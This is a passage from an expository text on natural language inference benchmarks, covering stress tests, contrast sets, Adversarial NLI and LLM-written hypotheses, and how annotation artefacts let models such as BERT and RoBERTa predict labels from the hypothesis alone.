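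The overall scores are hard to interpret because the labels are so uneven. The set contains 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%, more than any system in the paper. Glockner and colleagues therefore advise against using the set as a main test. The scores by category are more informative. The three models got 86% to 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, probably because they relied on the similarity between the sentences, as BERT did on HANS. But they also recognised 85% to 96% of the contradictions between colours and only 2% to 21% of those between ordinal numbers such as "fifth" and "16th", a difference that word overlap alone can't explain.

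Frequency in the training data explains much of it. For one of the models, Glockner and colleagues counted how often each word pair had appeared across the two sentences of a contradiction in SNLI. The model's accuracy was 40% for pairs that had never appeared this way, 71% for those that had appeared one to four times, and over 90% for those that had appeared at least five times. The model had learned many facts about how words relate one pair at a time. Pretraining on ordinary text supplies far more of these facts, which may be why the BERT-based models that Chien and Kalita tested did so well on this set.

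### The stress tests

Naik and colleagues chose what to test by studying the mistakes of an existing system, whereas Glockner and colleagues had chosen their phenomenon in advance. The system was the most accurate sentence encoder on MultiNLI at the time. A sentence encoder converts the premise and the hypothesis separately into lists of numbers and compares the lists. The researchers read 100 of the system's errors on each half of the development data and sorted them by apparent cause. On the matched half, 29% of the errors seemed to come from word overlap, where the model had answered "entailment" because the sentences shared many words or "neutral" because they shared few. Negation accounted for 13%, missing knowledge of the world for 12%, ambiguity for 6%, and antonyms, numbers, long premises and poor grammar for 3% to 5% each. The researchers could find no obvious cause for 26%.

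The tests cover word overlap, negation, antonyms, numbers, long premises and spelling, which is the only part of grammar tested. These categories account for a little over half of the errors. The tests leave out the unexplained errors (the second-largest group) and world knowledge, which is hard to test with a program.

The two competence tests require some reasoning. For antonyms, a program takes a sentence from MultiNLI, chooses an adjective or noun, works out which of its senses applies and replaces it with an opposite from WordNet. For example, a Joint Venture that "had justified itself by failure" becomes one that had done so "by success". The original and altered sentences are always labelled a contradiction. When three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, at least two accepted that label for 86%, so a perfect reader would not score 100%.

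MultiNLI contains few numbers, so the premises for the numerical test come from a collection of algebra problems. The program uses a few rules to write the hypotheses. If the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, then "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement" is an entailment. "Tim has less than 350 pounds" is a contradiction, and so is a hypothesis that gives any other exact figure. Swapping premise and hypothesis in the entailed pair gives a neutral one, because somebody with less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. The rules produced 7,596 pairs, and at least two of three checkers agreed with the label for 91% of a sample.

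The distraction tests add words that should not affect a pair's label. In one copy of MultiNLI's development data, the program adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis. The added statement is true in every possible situation, so the new hypothesis is true in exactly the same situations as the original. The premise therefore guarantees, rules out or leaves open the new hypothesis just as it did the original. The same reasoning applies to additions to the premise. The negation test adds "and false is not true", and the length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise.

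The noise test misspells one word of the hypothesis, either by swapping two neighbouring letters ("teh") or by replacing a letter with one beside it on the keyboard.

The table gives accuracy on the matched half. The first column of figures is for the encoder whose errors Naik and colleagues analysed. The other columns come from *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020), which repeated the tests with BERT and two similar pretrained models, XLNet and RoBERTa.

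| Test | 2017 encoder | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.2% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Antonyms | 15.1% | 64.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% |
| Numbers | 21.2% | 56.8% | 63.9% | 64.9% |
| "and true is true" added to hypothesis | 47.2% | 61.2% | 71.0% | 64.3% |
| "and false is not true" added to hypothesis | 39.5% | 57.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| "and true is true" added five times to premise | 48.2% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
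| Misspelled word | 51.1% | 79.5% | 83.5% | 85.3% |

On antonyms, the encoder and the other models that Naik and colleagues tested mostly answered "entailment", because a sentence and its altered copy share nearly every word. This is why the encoder scored only 15.1%. The models made the same mistake on numbers, and they also tended to answer "contradiction" for entailed hypotheses containing "more than" or "less than". Naik and colleagues suggest that crowd workers often used these phrases when writing contradictions for MultiNLI.

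The choice of starting model also affected the results. Naik and colleagues tested six systems, and the encoder whose errors the tests were based on scored lowest on four of the six tests, although it was the most accurate on the original pairs. Its design may explain some of this, since it relies on whole words and can't recognize misspelled ones. But tests based on one system's mistakes are likely to make that system look worse than the others.

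### Inference or tolerance of odd text

A model that fails the antonym test has failed at inference, because the altered word reverses the meaning of the sentence. Failures on the distraction tests are harder to interpret, because people don't normally end a sentence with "and true is true". A model may fail because the text is unlike anything in its training data, even if it can handle the inference.

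Naik and colleagues anticipated this objection and showed some of the pairs to people, whose answers matched the gold label 91% of the time when the phrase was in the hypothesis and 85% when it was repeated five times in the premise. People agree about as often on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so the additions don't confuse human readers much. But models may have learned from MultiNLI to give weight to the last words of a hypothesis. Crowd workers writing a neutral hypothesis usually add something the premise doesn't mention, so such additions are a reasonable sign of the neutral label.

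The errors fit this explanation better than the ones the tests' names suggest. A model that associates "not" with contradiction should answer "contradiction" more often when "and false is not true" is added. Naik and colleagues found no such increase. The models instead answered "neutral" more often, as they did after "and true is true", and the researchers concluded that the extra words had a stronger effect than the negation. Aspillaga and colleagues found the same tendency in BERT and XLNet, while RoBERTa mostly made the opposite mistake, labeling neutral pairs as entailments. A low score on the negation test is therefore poor evidence that a model misunderstands negation.

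Aspillaga and colleagues also tried adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis more than once. A single addition lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose with each repetition and was almost back to normal after five. Repetition should not have helped if XLNet could not work out that a true statement adds nothing. Perhaps it made the phrase easier to recognise as filler.

Training on the phrase helps only with that phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple model on data that included "and false is not true", and its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its score on the original pairs. When they used "green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0%. Naik and colleagues point out that people ignore such remarks without any practice, so the tests do expose a real weakness, which matters to anyone whose users write carelessly or include irrelevant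 material. But this weakness is different from being unable to draw inferences, and a single average over all the stress tests would mix the two. Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid this problem in their benchmark of formal proofs by requiring that harder tasks not get their difficulty from adversarial tricks or the quirks of particular models.

Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, make the alterations as easy as possible. They replace a word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis, which leaves the reasoning the same. For example, "girl" might become "boy" in both sentences. BERT and similar models supply the replacements by predicting words to fill the gap. A replacement must be at least as probable in its context as the original word, belong to the same word class and suit both sentences. It must also not already occur in the pair, because repeating a word could change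 the label. This would happen if "poodle" replaced "boy" in a pair whose premise is that two poodles and a boy are swimming and whose hypothesis is that only one boy is.

In the final check, one of the researchers read 100 altered pairs from each of three test sets and accepted between 91% and 100% of them. The method keeps the artefacts of the original data, so a model that relies on clues in the hypothesis can still do so. Models were about as accurate on the altered pairs as on the originals, but less consistent. Their scores fell when Zgreabăn and colleagues counted an original pair as solved only if the model also got more than about 60% of its altered versions right. These failures are much milder than those on the stress tests, which supports the view that unnatural wording contributed to the stress-test results. The study included two large language models, Gemma 2 with 9 billion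 parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, both far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Edits that change the label

A distraction test checks whether a model reacts to a change it should ignore. Small edits that change the correct label can show whether it also misses changes that matter. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the makers of every dataset write such edits by hand. The makers first list the phenomena the dataset is supposed to cover, then write several slightly edited versions of items from the test set, usually changing the label. An original item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*.

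One of their examples starts with a picture of two similar dogs standing face to face and a sentence that correctly describes it. Changing "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false. Small edits like these keep most of the original wording, including any accidental clues, so a model that relies on those clues will get some versions wrong.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, which did not include SNLI or MultiNLI, though some of the tasks are similar to NLI. In one task, a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original items to 61.1% on the edited ones. In another, which asks whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 85.7%. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets and scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so these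 were not much harder for humans. For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand items.

Experts are expensive and may never think of some edits. Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could replace them, because changing the label correctly usually requires a system that can already do the task. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless automates the edits for SNLI and MultiNLI, using a detailed computer grammar of English. The program analyses a sentence, changes one feature such as its tense, and generates a new sentence, and a fixed rule supplies the label. For example, if the premise moves to the future and the hypothesis to the past, every entailment or contradiction becomes neutral. "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice will be driving a car"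 leaves open whether she was playing the piano earlier.

RoBERTa scored 93% on the original MultiNLI pairs used for this change and 5% on the altered ones. When the program inserted "may" into the premise, accuracy fell from 91% to 15%. Changing both sentences to the passive, which preserves the label, lowered accuracy by only 4 points. However, the rules sometimes give the wrong label. Three experts who checked 100 altered pairs for Li and colleagues agreed with only 76% of the changed labels, compared with 92% of those meant to stay the same. For instance, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating". Wrong labels could explain a score of about 75%, but not 5%. The model had learned to ignore tense, perhaps because the two sentences of a training pair seldom describe different times. After training on altered pairs, it scored 99%.

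In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to revise 2,500 SNLI pairs to make each of the two other labels correct, without unnecessary changes. Some workers revised only the hypothesis, and others only the premise. In one neutral pair, the premise is that a man is standing on a river bank and the hypothesis is that he is fishing. A worker made it a contradiction by giving the man in the premise "only a camera". Three other workers checked each revised pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The test portion contains 1,600 revised pairs, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis.

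| BERT's training data | Original pairs | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The pairs with revised premises are the harder half because the hypothesis stays the same while the correct label changes, so any clue in the hypothesis now points to the wrong answer. Kaushik and colleagues trained a simpler model on SNLI hypotheses alone. It scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on those with revised premises, below the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label. BERT's drop on the same pairs suggests that it also relied heavily on the hypothesis.

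Comparing the two rows with 8,300 training pairs separates the effect of the revisions from the effect of more data. When the training data included revised pairs, BERT scored 20 points higher on revised premises and about 4 points lower on the original pairs.

Crowd workers are given a target label rather than a list of phenomena. Kaushik and colleagues sorted the edits into types only afterwards, including changed numbers, substituted objects and added details. Some of the resulting labels are debatable. One worker changed a woman cutting something with scissors to a woman reading about scissors, and the set treats this as contradicting "A woman uses a tool", though she could be using a tool while she reads. By contrast, Gardner and colleagues advise editors to record the phenomenon behind each edit from the start, so that scores can show which kinds of change a model misses.

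### Adversarial NLI

Gardner and colleagues also advise editors not to look at a model's answers while they work, because looking at them would fit the items to that model's behavior. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) deliberately made a current model part of the writing process because they wanted a benchmark that would last longer than GLUE.

A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk reads a short passage, the premise, and receives a target label. The worker writes a hypothesis to fit that label and immediately sees the probability the model assigns to each of the three labels. If the model's answer is correct, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it might have failed, and two other people judge the pair. When both agree with the worker, the pair counts as a verified error. When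 they disagree, a third person decides, and the researchers discard the pair if the dispute remains. Workers earn a bonus for every verified error, so they have little to gain from writing a hypothesis that doesn't fit its label.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on everything collected so far and started again with new passages.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
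| Model attacked | BERT | a group of RoBERTa models | a group of RoBERTa models |
| Data used to train it | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | the same and round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles, RTE-5 |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Verified errors, as a share of all attempts | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
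| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

FEVER is a collection of claims to be checked against Wikipedia. The training data include hypotheses that the model got right, but the development and test data contain only verified model errors. Some test pairs come from workers who contributed nothing to the training data, so a model can't benefit from having learned their writing habits.

One third-round passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed it knew the goose's name. This follows, since people can't chant a name without having one in mind, but the model answered "neutral". Fixed rules like those used for the stress tests would be unlikely to produce such a pair.

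The next table gives the original results. Guessing would score 33%. An asterisk marks a model from the group the workers were trying to fool in that round.

| Model | Trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| RoBERTa | FEVER, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3%* | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| BERT | rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
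| RoBERTa | FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4%* | 91.0% |
| BERT | FEVER, all rounds | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | FEVER, all rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | FEVER, all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

RoBERTa is the stronger model on MultiNLI and on round 1, which workers wrote against BERT. On round 2, the RoBERTa model that workers had written against scored 19.3%, while a BERT model with nearly the same training scored 32.6%. RoBERTa scored lower because the test contains only pairs that a RoBERTa model had got wrong. BERT's score is no better than guessing, so it doesn't show that BERT understood the pairs better. The ranking might well have been different if workers had written against BERT in all three rounds. XLNet, which no round was written against, has the best scores on rounds 2 and 3 after training on all the data.

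Adversarial NLI depends only partly on the model it was written against. Nie and colleagues picked a RoBERTa model at random from the group for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single training run. BERT scored at or below chance, which shows that the two types of model shared many weaknesses. But a model's score on Adversarial NLI still depends on both how hard the inferences are and how closely the model resembles the one attacked.

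### What "hard for this model" leaves out

Adversarial NLI also has no list of phenomena, so a linguist had to read 500 development pairs from each round and tag them afterwards to find out what they test. Vanderwende and colleagues had done much the same for the first RTE challenge. More than half of the Adversarial NLI pairs required outside facts or several steps of reasoning. Inferences involved numbers in 38% of the first-round pairs and far fewer of the third-round ones, while the share that relied on word meaning rose from 13% to 27%.

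Many pairs have two or more of these tags, since the percentages for the first round add up to 157. The goose pair, for example, has one tag for facts and another for working out what a phrase refers to. So, as with the GLUE diagnostic items, a wrong answer doesn't show which ability a model lacks. The proportions also depend on what the workers tried and what the passages contained. Wikipedia biographies are full of dates, which makes arithmetic about ages an obvious way to try to fool a model.

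The stress tests can show what training on such a mixture improves. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa with and without the Adversarial NLI training data. Adding the data raised accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on the numerical test and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. Scores on the tests for added negation and word overlap hardly changed, at about 62% and 67%, although Nie and colleagues describe the data as useful against these too. The adversarial pairs had exposed a weakness with numbers that training could reduce, but the overall score would not have shown this without a separate test for numbers.

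Nie and colleagues argue that a fixed test set soon becomes too easy, whereas their procedure can continue for as long as people can fool the models. If the benchmark stops being difficult, researchers can collect another round against a newer model. Unlike HANS, the procedure can also expose shortcuts that nobody had suspected.

The error rates support part of this argument. On Wikipedia passages, verified errors fell from 18.3% of attempts in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third, and workers needed more attempts to find one. These rates measure how easily people can fool a model, and they are arguably more useful than the accuracy figures because they cover all attempts, not only the successful ones. But changing the test set each round makes results hard to compare over time. A model that scores 45% on the third round would have very little in common with one that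 scores 45% on a future fourth round. New rounds can show that models still make mistakes, but a fixed set such as FraCaS or HANS is better for showing whether a particular mistake has disappeared.

### Using language models as the writers

Each verified error in Adversarial NLI took almost five minutes of work on average, so new rounds require a lot of labor. Recent projects use large language models to write the hypotheses instead. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) gives a model an SNLI premise and a target label and asks for a short hypothesis that fits the label. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole loop. It gives Llama 4 Scout a premise, a target label and one similar example for each of the three labels. Llama writes a hypothesis, and the program keeps the pair only if the model under attack, a small version of RoBERTa, gets it wrong. Three other language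 models then judge the pair, and the program discards it unless all three choose the target label. The attacked model trains on the remaining pairs, and the loop starts again.

Both projects produce training data, and the same method would have an important limitation for making tests. In Adversarial NLI, people decide whether the model or the writer is wrong, whereas Kazoom and colleagues use three language models as judges and discard any pair that even one of them gets wrong. The surviving pairs can expose weaknesses in a small RoBERTa model, but by design, larger models already answer them correctly. A test made this way could not show where the judges fail, and the writing model may leave artefacts of its own in the hypotheses.

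## Artefacts: clues to the label that the construction leaves behind

Besides negating the premise, crowd workers have other habits that tie words to labels. A worker who has to contradict "Two dogs are running through a field" can write "The dogs are asleep", and a similar sentence contradicts almost any premise in which people or animals are doing something. Each pair is still correctly labelled, so people who check pairs one at a time won't notice the pattern, but a program trained on the whole collection can easily learn it.

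In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how well these habits predict the label in SNLI and MultiNLI. They trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words, pairs of neighbouring words and, for MultiNLI, strings of four characters. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on the matched half of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.3% and 35.4%, respectively.

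### Words that give away the label

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The top of the fraction is the share of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. The bottom is what that share would be if the word and the label were unrelated. PMI is therefore zero if they are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance.

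A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, gets the highest possible PMI, although the pattern could easily be chance. The researchers therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The table shows the effect on two words with invented counts, assuming that the three labels are equally common.

| Word | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | PMI with contradiction | PMI after adding 100 |
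|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 290 | 5 | 5 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| zeppelin | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.02 |

Of the 300 hypotheses that contain "nobody", 290 are contradictions. This is 2.9 times the expected third, and the natural logarithm of 2.9 is 1.06. Adding 100 to the count for each label changes the figures to 390 of 600, or 1.95 times the expected share. With the same addition, the logarithm for "zeppelin" drops to almost zero.

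The real data contain clues like these:

| Label | Typical clues | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "at least" | replacing a dog or a guitar with something more general |
| neutral | "tall", "sad", "favorite", "because", clauses of purpose | adding a plausible detail that the premise doesn't mention |
| contradiction | "nobody", "no", "never", "sleeping", "cat" | negating the premise, or replacing the dog in the picture |

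SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of an entailment contains "animals" and "outdoors", and their example of a neutral sentence has the puppies running "to catch a stick".

Hypothesis length is also a clue to the label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have made many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. HANS tests for a shortcut based on this kind of overlap. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect the overlap because it isn't given the premise.

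Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched half, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. These gaps suggest that clues in the hypotheses contributed a good deal to its overall scores of 86.5% and 77.0%. But DIIN must also have used the premises, since it got most of the hard items right.

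Clues can also be whole phrases. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. They built a harder test from SNLI items in which every telltale phrase points to the wrong label. InferSent, an older model without BERT's kind of pretraining, scored 97.2% where the phrases pointed to the right label and 58.9% where they pointed to the wrong one. RoBERTa scored 98.9% and 75.8%, so pretraining appears to make models depend less on clues, though they still use them.

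### Ten data sets compared

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten data sets. The last two columns give accuracy on the test data, or on the matched development data for MultiNLI.

| Data set | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers writing to a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
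| MultiNLI | workers writing to a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates about who did what in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | answers to science questions, reworded as statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | programs that generate likely facts | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | sentences with one word replaced by a possible paraphrase | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | sentences with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
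| ADD-1 | sentences with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | captions changed by rule | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | simplified captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The classifier beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Relative to this baseline, the gains were largest where people had written hypotheses to fit a given label, but Poliak and colleagues found no consistent relation between the other ways of building a dataset and the results. On SPR, the classifier even beat the best published result for a model that used both sentences (80.6%).

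A high score doesn't always mean that the data are faulty. SPR hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows the words can label without a premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as knowledge of the world rather than an error in the data, though such items are still poor tests of inference. FN+ has a more obvious fault, because replacing a word with a bad paraphrase can produce ungrammatical hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations", and the bad grammar suggests non-entailment. In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly labeled as entailments were grammatical, compared with 20% of those correctly labeled as non-entailments.

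### Hypotheses written by language models

Replacing crowd workers with language models can make the clues stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and collected new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the three new collections, compared with 72% on SNLI. A simpler classifier that could use only ten words scored over 60% on each new collection, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

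The three models reused words and phrases far more than people did. In GPT-4's training set of about 134,000 pairs, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times, usually in a hypothesis that contradicts what the people in the premise are doing. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as often. Llama's neutral hypotheses reused "someone" and "catch", which both appear in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis.

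Checking the labels would not have revealed these artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak judged 300 pairs from each collection and agreed with 94.3% of the labels in GPT-4's and 92.7% of those in SNLI. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premise and label, so they were not just copies of SNLI's. But GPT-4's hypotheses did contain some of the same clues to the label as the workers' hypotheses. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on SNLI's.

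All three models date from 2023, and the study used their unfiltered answers to a single prompt. Newer models or prompts that ask for variety may leave weaker clues, but test set makers would have to check this.

### What a hypothesis-only test can miss

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses contain clues. A low one does not show that a data set is clean, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate with an altered version of SNLI. They added one meaningless code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two together determined the label:

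| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word predicts the label by itself. A test that uses only the hypotheses, or only the premises, can't detect the code. But a model given both sentences can get every label right from the two code words alone.

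Feng and colleagues also found a weaker clue of this type in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the premise. The version with the noun correctly labelled 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. For example, given only the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", it correctly answered "contradiction". In similar training pairs, the premise describes a child smiling at a camera.

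A low score can also mean that the classifier had too little to learn from. SICK looks clean in the table of ten data sets, where the classifier trained on SICK's own small training set. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, instead trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses and tested it on SICK. They measured how often it ranks an item with a given label above one without it; guessing would score 0.50. The classifier scored 0.63, so SICK does contain clues, some of which resemble SNLI's. On JOCI the same classifier scored 0.51, and one trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46, so MultiNLI's clues were slightly misleading there.

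Poor data can also lower the hypothesis-only score. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports lower hypothesis-only scores with new instructions for crowd workers than with the usual ones, but warns that the new data may be of lower quality.

It therefore makes sense to run at least one other check that uses both sentences, such as shuffling the words of the premise and the hypothesis. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which models came close to the best scores on SNLI and MultiNLI with shuffled words, which suggests that many of the pairs hardly test grammar.

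### Clues in diagnostic sets

Diagnostic sets usually have more closely controlled wording than crowdsourced ones, but the way they are built can still leave clues to the label. For example, most items testing a phenomenon may share one label. In SPR, 96.3% of the hypotheses about whether something stayed still during an event have the same label, so a model can score 96% on them by always giving that label. Makers can check for this imbalance by calculating the most common label's share of the items for each phenomenon. They can correct it by adding items with the less common labels, for instance by swapping premise and hypothesis where that changes the label.

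A template or an edit can also be tied to one label. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) checked for this in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* while building HEntailment, a Hebrew benchmark of 173,460 pairs published in November 2026. They took entailments from existing Hebrew data, such as summaries paired with their articles, and made contradictions by editing the entailed hypotheses with fixed rules. For each rule, they trained a classifier to tell the edited hypotheses from the entailed ones without seeing the premises, a task on which guessing would score 0.50.

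| Edit rule | Score without the premise | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| negate the verb | 0.98 | dropped |
| reverse a modal verb | 0.96 | dropped |
| negate "there is" | 0.95 | dropped |
| reverse the order of events | 0.94 | dropped |
| swap a time expression | 0.82 | dropped |
| replace an adjective with its opposite | 0.71 | kept |
| swap one person for another | 0.52 | kept |

They also dropped a sixth rule, which changed how certain a statement was. The rules they kept mostly replace a detail with another of the same kind. One rule changes a year by one to nine, so that "The inflation rate in Israel in 1952 was 66%" becomes a statement about 1949, and the new year is no more a sign of contradiction than the original.

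The finished HEntailment benchmark still contains some clues to the label. On a sample with equal numbers of each label, the stronger of two hypothesis-only classifiers scored 42.4%, where guessing would give 33.3%. It scored 57.8% on HebNLI, a Hebrew translation of MultiNLI, after training on the same number of examples. Dropping the rules also left HEntailment with no contradictions made by negating a verb. That may be acceptable in a general benchmark, but a diagnostic set for negation has to include negation, so its makers would need to put "not" into entailed and neutral hypotheses as well as contradictory ones.

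In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) recommend, as a rule of thumb, that when a set is made by editing existing items, the edits should change the label about half the time. If a word favours one label in the original items, it will favour the opposite label in the edited items when every edit reverses the label, and neither label when half of them do. They tested this on two existing sets of hand-edited items. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the label 43% of the time, and nearly all the clues disappeared. In a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many clues as the originals. The calculation behind the rule assumes that edits to different words are independent, which Gardner and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

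Implausible or ungrammatical hypotheses are another clue, as in FN+. To check for them, someone who doesn't know the labels can mark the odd hypotheses in a sample, and the makers can then compare how often they occur under each label. The makers can fix the problem by discarding odd sentences or by choosing words that always fit together, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS. Keinan and Tsarfaty used a language model to filter out any edited hypothesis that was not grammatical Hebrew.

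The topic of a neutral hypothesis can also reveal its label, but only when it is read with the premise. Keinan and Tsarfaty took their neutral hypotheses from other documents, and a sentence about football paired with a premise about inflation would be easy to label neutral. They therefore chose sentences on topics similar to the premise's. This is sensible, although their own comparison does not show that it made the task harder. For four of the five sources, a model trained and tested on the similar sentences scored higher than one trained and tested on distant ones.

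Finally, the items may overlap with public text used to pretrain a model. This clue does not depend on wording, so a hypothesis-only classifier trained from scratch will not reveal it. All five sources of HEntailment were public before the tested models appeared, and Keinan and Tsarfaty did not measure the overlap. Test makers can search for their sentences in pretraining text where the developer has published it, and can compare scores on public items with scores on newly written ones. Writing new sentences and keeping the answers private is more reliable, but it takes more work than reusing old data.

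### Why deleting the easy items can backfire

The makers of a test set can try to remove such clues by deleting every item that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, but Gururangan and colleagues explain why this may only replace one clue with another. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "no", of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments. A classifier that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever "no" appears gets the 80 right, so the makers delete them. "No" never occurs in a contradiction among the remaining 20, so a model can use the word to rule that label out.

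Deletion also removes useful examples. A pair in which "dog" becomes "animal" may be easy because "animal" is a clue to entailment, but it also tests a real relation between words. Gardner and colleagues add that "nobody" occurs almost only in contradictions in SNLI, so strict filtering could remove the word from the data. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead, which for "no" would mean writing more neutral and entailed hypotheses that contain it.

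Filtering is also limited by the classifiers that do it. Answers that a group of simple classifiers could identify were removed from SWAG, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a situation. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the best early model scored 59% and that BERT soon reached 86%. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were just difficult enough to get past the filters.

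Still, filtering can reduce artefacts. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected because its items were ambiguous to a model during training. Far fewer words in this subset were correlated with a particular label than in a random sample of the same size.

### Is every informative word an artefact?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should give any information about the label. In a film review, "amazing" usually signals praise, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, and a competent reader can tell these uses apart. By this standard, any word that occurs more often with one label than with the others is an artefact, even if the connection seems natural.

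They test each word with a standard statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

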